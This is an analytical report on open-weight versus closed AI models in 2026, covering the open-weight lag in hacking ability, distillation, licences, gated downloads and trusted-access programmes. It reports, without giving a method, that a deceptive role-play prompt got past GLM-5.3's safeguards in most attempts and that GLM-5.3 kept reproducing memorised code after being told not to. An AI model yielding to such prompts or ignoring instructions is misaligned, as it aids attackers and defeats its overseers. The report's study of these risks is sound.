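The industry's record on disclosure is also poor. 世界新聞網's *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試* describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers had published safety results for 31 of the models (3.6%), and for only nine by the day of release. They may have run other tests privately. DeepSeek has since done somewhat better. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company commissioned an independent assessment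 of its V4-Pro-0813 model from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November.

The policy treats API access and weight releases separately, so DeepSeek could sell an L3 model through its API without releasing the weights. It would be in the same position as Alibaba, which had released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B by 4 December, according to TechNode. That model's name implies 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as Qwen4-Max has.

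### What else a hosted model withholds

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't show customers the raw text. According to *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post by the software company Mozilla.ai, customers receive the answer, sometimes a summary of the reasoning, and an encrypted block. Their software can store the block and send it back with the next request, so the model continues from where it stopped. Customers can't read the block or convert it for another company's model. Alibaba does something similar with Qwen4-Max, and TecAdmin tells programmers to return that model's encrypted block unchanged.

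The hidden reasoning therefore carries over to a new product if the new scaffold stores the blocks and sends them back, but it doesn't carry over to a new model. The user can pass on conclusions in plain text, but the new model has to reconstruct the thinking behind them. People who run an open-weight model can read everything it generates, including its reasoning, though ChinaTalk notes that developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and training code private.

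The post cites OpenAI's figures to show how much stored reasoning can help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 38.3% once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between turns and automatically condense long conversations. OpenAI was studying its own product, and it measured the benefit from keeping the reasoning, not from hiding it. A model with readable reasoning might gain just as much. Mozilla.ai also has a reason to stress the problem, because it is building a rival product that it says avoids this kind of lock-in. Still, the post's technical point holds for anyone who wants to change models halfway through a long task. Hiding the reasoning probably also makes distillation harder.

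### Policy, habit or legal duty

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have long kept the weights of their flagship models closed, which suits their businesses. No general American law appears to require this. ChinaTalk mentions an American export rule of January 2025 that used the same computing threshold as the Chinese draft, but the government rescinded it that May. The US government has also intervened in who may use a hosted model. KSAT reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and that the restrictions were later lifted.

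The habit of keeping weights closed can be firm if it is profitable, and it has lasted through several generations of models. Meta's example shows that a company can change its mind within a year. DeepSeek has gone further by putting its conditions in writing, but it applies them itself and can rewrite them. China's licence requirement would be a legal duty, although it would regulate the release of weights without forbidding it.

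The clearest sign that the practice of keeping weights closed is weakening would be OpenAI, Anthropic or Google publishing the weights of a current flagship. Another small model like gpt-oss wouldn't count unless it came close to the company's best hosted model. Meta seems the American company most likely to do so first, since it has published flagships before. In China the practice is still forming, and DeepSeek's first L3 model will be a better guide to it than the policy. If DeepSeek publishes that model's weights and lets outsiders examine the safety margin, it will show that a frontier model can remain open under its rules. If it offers the model only through its API, China's best-known open developer will also have a closed flagship.

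## How soon downloadable models catch up

Keeping a flagship model's weights closed limits access to its abilities only until someone releases an equally capable model with downloadable weights, a delay known as the open-weight lag. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight months, but they cover different abilities, and an average for general ability may be a poor guide to the lag in hacking.

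### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers plot the best closed score and the best open score over time. The vertical distance between the two lines shows how much better the closed models are. The horizontal distance is the lag, which is how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag for a single open model. If the model was released on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S, the lag is D − T.

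The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, and that gap is the lag. The lag doesn't measure how long an open model would need to reach 60, which Claude Fable 5 had already scored. It is also calculated on release day, when it is shortest, and then grows by a month every month until someone publishes a better open model.

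*Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the period since January 2026. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap grew from about seven points to about eight, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This change is too small to call a trend. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of just over four months in a September 2026 report, according to Tom's Hardware. The article gives only that figure, so it is hard to tell how independent Mozilla's estimate is of Epoch's.

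The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models. Open models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated attack on a company network. On the short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The simulated attack had 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking at the time. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, and the headline range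 fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 at hacking. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are closed models that came out about six and four months before GLM-5.2, respectively. Signal and Syntax reports that CAISI had earlier estimated V4-Pro to be about eight months behind across several fields. AISI put the same model five months behind, based on short hacking tasks.

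| Tester | Date | Open model | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available | General | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Several fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Leading models | General | Just over 4 months |
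| CAISI | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag can look shorter than it is when developers train models on tasks that resemble a well-known test, or when test questions leak into training data. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored much lower on a benchmark free of such leaks. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. Correct answers recalled this way are poor evidence of skill.

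Other problems make the lag look longer. AISI didn't adjust its setup to get the most out of the open models. It also ran them through outside hosts, which may serve slightly worse copies than the developer would.

AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, so it can't be used for biology, where Amodei thinks attackers may have a heavy advantage. Older, narrower evidence on biology comes from OpenAI's August 2025 test of gpt-oss. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Leading Chinese open models did about as well. The lag in biology may therefore already have been short, though a written test doesn't show what someone could do in a laboratory.

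### The forecast for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It gave the model only to selected organisations because Mythos could build working cyberattacks on its own. If AISI's measured lag of four to seven months holds, a downloadable equivalent would appear between 7 August and 7 November. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, similarly said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to Figueiredo (2026), *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. But AISI cautioned in July that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos's jump.

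In July the early end of that window looked unlikely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model performed significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder reports that it was the best open model yet at hacking, but failed at the hardest stages of building an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to attack.

Then Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, which is further training of the same base model. Z.ai also says that hacking ability developed faster than it expected. A developer of open models can therefore make up several months in one field without training a new base model, and forecasts based on earlier averages won't predict this.

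*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concluded in September that models like Mythos "have now arrived". Its main evidence is ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On a second, internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked 4% of the target programs, Mythos 6% and Kimi K3 none (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos on both tests are small enough that they could be due to chance.

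Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures also show that GLM-5.3 is strong, though further behind than Anthropic found. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 narrowly beats Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws. But it scores 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and on another test it completes 130 attack tasks against 247. Scoring may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result, since ExploitBench can give partial credit for an unfinished exploit, while Anthropic's 50 and 56 count only complete ones. Mythos 5 is also somewhat better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

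The independent results disagree too. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the frontier, which would put it level with the frontier in April, and so with Mythos Preview. Epoch estimates a lag of six to seven months. If that is counted from the August release, it would put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier in January or February, before Mythos Preview. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical, and Astra is much newer than Mythos Preview.

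GLM-5.3 probably matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, near the early end of the forecast, but not at hacking as a whole. This partial match gave outsiders much of what Anthropic had withheld. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods, such as a deceptive role-play prompt, to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

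Open models' lag in hacking could lengthen even if they keep pace at everything else, because the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their November models.

### The hardware it takes

Someone who downloads a model still needs a computer with enough memory to hold it. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers often store weights at 16 bits each, but users can compress them to four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality.

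ChinaTalk counted Kimi K3 among the Chinese models with at least two trillion parameters. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, puts GLM-5.2 at 744 billion, and GLM-5.3 uses the same base. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A common AI server has eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at four bits | Fits on one eight-H100 server? |
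|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | At least 2 trillion | At least 1,000 GB | No |
| GLM-5.3 | About 744 billion | About 372 GB | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | Yes, and on some desktop computers |

Kimi K3 needs at least two such servers or one with newer chips. Eight H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes, which would be enough only if the model has fewer than about 2.25 trillion parameters. These figures leave out the working memory a model needs for long tasks, which can be considerable.

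Hardware therefore stops a casual user from running the largest models at home, but not a company, government or criminal group that can rent a server. Hardware is also a weak barrier to running the Flash model. The blogger jyn, writing about the release in September, estimated that the necessary hardware costs $5,000 to $15,000, and expected a desktop Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory to produce about 30 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, producing a million tokens takes more than nine hours. That is slow for an agent working on a long attack, but an attacker can leave the machine running overnight or buy a second one.

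The smaller model, Flash, is also capable enough to be worth running. Anthropic's researchers gave it public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices, according to Kumari. The test doesn't show that Flash could find new flaws as cheaply.

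Ordinary hardware may soon run more capable models. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Zhang's longer estimate of the open-weight lag, six months to a year, probably comes from that study.

### Distillation as a leak

Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It takes many requests, but each one can look like ordinary use. A rate limit on each account slows this down, but the competitor can spread the requests over many accounts.

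In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that distillers had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude. The number comes from Anthropic's own monitoring, and outsiders have no obvious way to check it. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how the distillation affected the copying models.

A White House memorandum of 23 April argued that distilled copies perform comparably to the original on selected benchmarks but do not reproduce its full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and gives GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. Distillation makes the measured lag look shorter than the real one if the memorandum is right, but it may also shorten the real lag if Lebovic is right. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was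 so much weaker than American models at building exploits.

Distillation can copy only what a model will output. When developers' models refuse dangerous requests, or answer them only for vetted customers, a distiller has fewer examples to learn from. But general programming skill carries over to hacking, and any paying customer can collect examples of that skill from a hosted model. A distiller can therefore copy much of the programming skill that hacking requires and add attack training separately. It is not known whether Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. To measure how much distillation contributes, researchers could train two copies of the same open model, one with a closed model's outputs and one without, and compare them on tests that neither developer has seen.

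### Whether a few months are worth having

The lag is useful if defenders fix flaws faster during those months than they otherwise would. They did find more flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, vetted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos. Anthropic's total is a developer's claim about its own programme, but the other two sources also indicate an increase.

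A fix protects only the machines it is installed on. jyn thinks deployment is the hard part, because a power grid may run on very old software and can't simply restart for an update. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which turned eight of them into working exploits. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had also built exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 per exploit.

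A head start of several months therefore helps most with old flaws that defenders can find and repair before the open model is released. For flaws discovered later, attackers and defenders both have a capable model, and the outcome depends on whether users install the fix in days or in months.

It is also unclear how much of the head start came from restricting Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses the objection that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public, equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If so, attackers could have gained similar capabilities in April by getting past OpenAI's safeguards. The later release of a downloadable model still mattered because attackers no longer had to get past a host's safeguards.

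Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the same systems could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. ORF Middle East points out that American developers limit their best hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations, though nobody can list in advance who will be attacked next. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes a similar case for small security teams. Z.ai also says it has documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. An organisation without access to the restricted models may therefore be safer if open models catch up sooner, provided it has the staff to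 use them.

Attackers don't necessarily wait for the best open model. Ding and Anderson report CrowdStrike's finding about attacks with a DeepSeek model. This is evidence of real use, which Kapoor and colleagues lacked in 2024, but it doesn't establish that the attacks would have failed without the model. Price may also influence which model attackers choose. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A cheap model several months behind may be good enough for a criminal attacking poorly defended companies, in which case delaying the next open model would make little difference.

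The best test of the lag's value would be whether most affected machines had fixes for the flaws that defenders found with Mythos before August by the day Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic and its partners could publish the date of each fix, and software makers could estimate the share of affected machines that had installed it by then. If most had, the delay gave real protection; otherwise, it mainly gave defenders a longer list of flaws to repair. Investigators would also need to record which model an attacker used, whether it was hosted or downloaded, and whether defenders had already found the flaw with Mythos before August.

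## Licences and gated downloads for open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop people from running the model, but it can attach a licence that restricts its use and require people to fill in a form before downloading. Both limits are easy to evade in private, and audits suggest that many programmers also ignore the licences in public.

### What the licences permit and forbid

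Under copyright law, nobody but the owner of a work may copy, alter or distribute it without the owner's permission. A licence gives that permission on conditions, and someone who breaks the conditions can lose it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), for example, is a licence written for one model. Anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes the model, agrees to the terms and may use, copy, modify and share the model for free. If they break a term, Meta may end the agreement, and they must then delete the model.

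Disputes under Meta's licence agreement go to the courts of California. Because the agreement is between Meta and the user, Meta would be the one to sue over a forbidden use, and anyone harmed by that use would probably have to rely on other laws. Meta's options are less clear against someone who got the file from a third party and never clicked to accept the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them. If copyright doesn't protect them, Meta would have to persuade a court that using the model amounted to accepting a contract.

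Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of the licence, forbids many uses, including military work, espionage, malware, running critical infrastructure and practising medicine or law without authorisation. It also forbids removing the model's safety measures, although copies of open models altered to remove their refusals circulate anyway. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations, so it relies at least partly on other people to notice them.

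Another clause requires a company to get a separate licence, which Meta can refuse, if the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. A company that passes the threshold later is not affected. Llama 2's licence had the same threshold in 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, and also barred people from using the model to improve other companies' language models. Llama 4's licence allows this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". These clauses seem aimed more at Meta's rivals than at misuse.

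Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) cover the Gemma models released before Gemma 4. Anyone who passes one of these models on must write Google's use restrictions into their own agreement with the next user. Hosting counts as passing it on, so a company that offers Gemma through an API must bind its customers to the restrictions too. The terms also cover models distilled from Gemma. Google reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but the terms don't explain how, and Google has no obvious way to reach a copy on someone else's computer. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the newest models would be released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such restrictions.

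Apache 2.0 and the similar MIT licence let people use a model for any purpose. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which include the OpenRAIL versions for openly released models, add bans on uses such as surveillance or generating misinformation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that these bans overlap heavily across licences in both purpose and wording.

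| Licence | Forbidden uses | Condition for large companies | Duty when passing the model on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | None | None | Include the licence text and notices |
| RAIL family | Particular harmful uses | Usually none | Pass on the use restrictions |
| Gemma terms (before Gemma 4) | Google's list | None | Bind the next user to the list |
| Llama 4 | Meta's list | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Include the agreement and display "Built with Llama" |
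| GLM-5.3 | None | Security review for hosts with over $10 billion in revenue | Include the licence text, as under MIT |

### Z.ai's review of large hosts

American developers loosened their licence terms in 2026 while Chinese developers tightened theirs, according to Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0. The leading Chinese developers, many of which had used MIT or Apache licences in 2025, added conditions. Moonshot requires a commercial agreement from anyone who sells access to Kimi K3 or a fine-tuning service for it. MiniMax requires one from users above a certain revenue and prohibits some uses of its M3 model. Alibaba published its largest Qwen 3.8 model under a custom licence, so keeping Qwen4-Max closed in November was a reversal.

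Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. For GLM-5.3, it kept the MIT text almost word for word but added one condition, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model for any commercial purpose if the company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review involves, though the licence requires it to do so reasonably.

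A business counts as Model as a Service if it lets outsiders run or fine-tune a model with real control over the inputs, settings or training data. An app with the model built into particular features doesn't count, and neither does a service that only forwards requests to someone else's host. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence's English text never defines "affiliates", while the Chinese term has a definition in Chinese law. Noze concludes that for anyone smaller than the giant cloud companies, the licence works much like the MIT licence.

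Reviewing large hosts makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, but an attacker can use a smaller host, which needs no review, or rent a bare server and load the weights. The licence does not forbid hacking. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, which built a working exploit in Anthropic's test, is released under the standard MIT licence, so even the largest hosts can offer it without a review.

### From the request form to the file

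Some developers make people ask before they can download a model. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page that copies an application form from Z.ai, illustrates the usual steps:

1. A visitor finds the page and can read the description, but can't open the files.
2. The visitor logs in or creates an account, and reads the conditions.
3. The visitor fills in the form and submits a request.
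4. The page's owner reviews the request by hand. Other owners let the site approve everyone who completes the form.
5. The site unlocks the files for that account, and the visitor downloads them.

A gated download site checks a user's account only when it sends the files. After that, anyone with a copy can run the model, and a single approved user can defeat the gate by uploading the files to a site that doesn't require approval. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

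Copies of a popular model multiply quickly. Z.ai did not gate downloads of GLM-5.3, and within eight days of its release other people had published several compressed versions. One set had 74,544 downloads by then, according to noze. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, later listed 37 compressed versions.

A gated download may restrict access very little, even before anyone shares a copy elsewhere. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of the research centre's assessment of AI developers, says that Llama 4's download page was gated but did not seem to restrict access substantially. The access form can still discourage casual users. It also gives the developer a record of who downloaded the model and accepted the licence, which would be useful evidence in a lawsuit.

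### What the audits found

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have carried out two large audits. In the first, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues collected licence data on about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that used any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the code to make sure that each project loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment, then compared the model's licence with the project's.

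Of 362,424 links between a model and a project that used it, 35.5% had conflicting licences. In most of these conflicts, the model had a special AI licence with use restrictions and the project had a permissive one such as MIT. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such models kept a licence of the same kind. Choosing a different licence for the project would resolve an estimated 86.4% of the conflicts, so most were probably careless rather than deliberate.

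The conflict rate depends heavily on the rules used to define a conflict. When the researchers applied the European Union's table of compatible licences to the same links, the rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%. They blame the table's omission of AI licences, which is a fair criticism. But 35.5% may still be too high, because a project can name a model in its code and leave each user to download it from Hugging Face. Such a project doesn't contain the model, so it is debatable whether it has to repeat the model's terms.

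The 2026 audit checked compliance with the much simpler conditions of permissive licences. Jewitt and colleagues took 4,077 models and 16,408 applications labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (another permissive licence) and scanned their files for the licence text and a copyright notice. Of the models, 95.8% lacked the text and only 3.2% had both. Of the applications, 74.2% had both for their own licence, but only 5.75% kept the notice of a model that had supplied one properly. The problem often starts when a publisher labels a model "MIT" but leaves out the text that grants the permission. People who rely on the label may then have no legal right to use the model.

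The audits are good evidence that programmers pay little attention to licence terms, but they don't measure how often anyone breaks a ban on dangerous uses. Neither audit examined what people did with the models, and a project could be harmless or malware whether or not it included the required notices.

### The missing lawsuits

There seems to be no public case of a developer suing someone, or ending their licence, over a forbidden use of an open-weight model. Developers may have sent private warnings. They would also have trouble finding breaches, because the tools for tracking them are "severely lacking", according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*.

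The best-known alleged licence breach dates from 2024, when reports said that Chinese military researchers had built on Llama despite Meta's ban on military use. Meta answered that any such use was unauthorised and against its policy. Özcan and colleagues treat the case as a sign that licence terms are often hard to enforce. The researchers were identifiable because the reports drew on their published papers, but the licence was hard to enforce against them because a Californian court has little power over a Chinese military institute.

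There is good reason to think that licences don't bind anonymous users, since the developer usually can't see the breach and has nobody to sue. Licences may bind large hosting companies, but no court has tested this, and the argument rests on the companies' incentives. A big cloud company advertises the models it offers, has plenty of money to lose, and sells to businesses whose lawyers read licences. Brand and Lambert think that the vague wording of Z.ai's clause discourages companies from adopting the model, which it could do only if they took the clause seriously.

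The GitHub projects don't fit either group. Their code is public and their owners are often easy to contact, yet most dropped the licence terms of the models they used. Being identifiable evidently makes little difference if nobody is checking. A licence probably binds a company only when the company is identifiable, has something to lose and is subject to a court that would enforce the terms.

### Hosts as chokepoints

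A government can regulate a company whether or not the company has accepted a licence. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by the legal website Lawfare, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. But he argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are places many users have to go through, such as companies that host models, download sites, and cloud companies that rent out processors.

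US government restrictions on a host can cut off all customers' access to a model, as happened with two closed models in June. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic switched both off for all its customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

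Many people also use open models through hosts. National Law Review puts Chinese models at about 61% of mid-2026 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. Some of those Chinese models may be closed, and the figure leaves out people who run their own copies. Even so, rules for hosts would affect many users, especially of models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. Export law can also apply to companies that don't host models. National Law Review warns that a business subject to American export controls may risk violating them by how it uses a Chinese model.

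Controls on hosts would affect skilled attackers least, because they can move to a host in another country or run a small model such as GLM-5.3 Flash on their own hardware. Strict rules in one country might also drive honest customers to foreign hosts with weaker checks. These controls therefore look useful against casual misuse and for the largest models, but weak against a capable group with its own computers.

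GLM-5.3 is an unusually good test of whether licences bind large hosts, because the full model has the review clause and Flash doesn't. If the biggest cloud companies offer Flash but not the full model, or announce that they have passed Z.ai's review, the clause is probably working, though the cost of running the larger model could also explain why they offer only Flash. If they sell both without a review and Z.ai does nothing, the clause has no force in practice. The best evidence that bans on particular uses work would be a court judgment against someone who broke one. Researchers could test the chokepoint argument more quickly by sending the same harmful requests to many hosts of one open model and counting how many refuse or close the account.

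## Identity checks and trusted access

A developer that hosts its model can check its customers far more thoroughly than a download form does. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic set up programmes to do this for computer security. People who pass get a model that refuses fewer requests, and some get a model that the public can't use.

Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a request to find flaws looks much the same whoever sends it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) accepts this and adds that restrictions on such requests had hindered honest work. The company therefore decided to consider who was asking as well as what they asked.

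### From an ordinary account to a model that refuses less

A small penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, might want a model to write exploits. The steps below combine the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with OpenAI's rules for Daybreak, its programme for security work.

1. The firm opens an ordinary account, which gives it the public models. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, will review code and write patches but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains.
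2. The person applying shows a government photo ID. Anthropic wants the physical document, not a photocopy, and may ask for a live selfie.
3. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. For offensive work Anthropic also wants proof of competence, such as a testing accreditation. A small firm without one needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent redacted contract, report or client reference.
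4. The firm strengthens its login. Anthropic requires a second login factor that phishing can't capture, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual members since September.
5. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted security model, the firm registers the network addresses it will use. A thief who steals the firm's API key then can't use it from elsewhere.
6. An administrator turns on access for a particular team or project. At OpenAI, the user or the user's software must also switch on reduced refusals for the request.

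A customer can therefore pass every check and still get the standard refusals because somebody missed a setting. This may partly explain why security researchers told the Royal United Services Institute that they didn't understand what access they had received.

The second and third steps establish who the customer is, and the fourth and fifth make the account hard to steal. None of them establishes what the customer intends, so a front company with a year of history and two certified testers might well pass. Anthropic also relies on the customer's own statements for some security measures, such as background checks on staff, although its console enforces others by keeping a project inactive until the settings are correct.

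Both companies continue to monitor customers after admitting them. Anthropic exempts some organisations but otherwise requires members to let it retain their data, because it can't investigate misuse without records. OpenAI requires a separate safety-processing arrangement before a customer can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

These checks largely still apply when a user switches products. Members of Anthropic's programme can use their access through several cloud companies and some third-party platforms once they link those accounts to their approved one. OpenAI offers both of its tiers on Amazon Bedrock. It forbids members to resell their access or build it into a product for customers, except through a separate partner programme. Anthropic lets an approved firm do security work for clients, provided the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. These checks and restrictions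 no longer apply if a user switches to an open-weight model.

### OpenAI's programme from February to November

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, individuals verified their identity online, companies asked an OpenAI representative for access, and researchers who needed the most permissive models applied to an invitation-only tier.

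In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". The top tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. The company didn't think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it would use objective criteria such as identity checks and automate them over time.

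The present tiers date from 10 August. Daybreak Blue, the tier for most defenders, removed the server-side screening of security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model at the time. Daybreak Red gave access to separate models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6 Cyber. These models also have weaker trained refusals.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced that both tiers, Blue and Red, were open to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few held Red as an exception. Blue had also become less useful to individuals, because for them it reduced refusals only on GPT-6 Sol and earlier models. On GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they had the same safeguards as the public. The programme had more members than in February, but access to OpenAI's strongest models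 with fewer refusals went almost entirely to organisations.

This departs from the April principle, but there is a case for it. A registered company has an address, a reputation and a contract, so OpenAI can trace it and hold it responsible more easily than a private person. However, this approach disadvantages independent researchers, who find many flaws without working for a security firm.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

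In *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the participants and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

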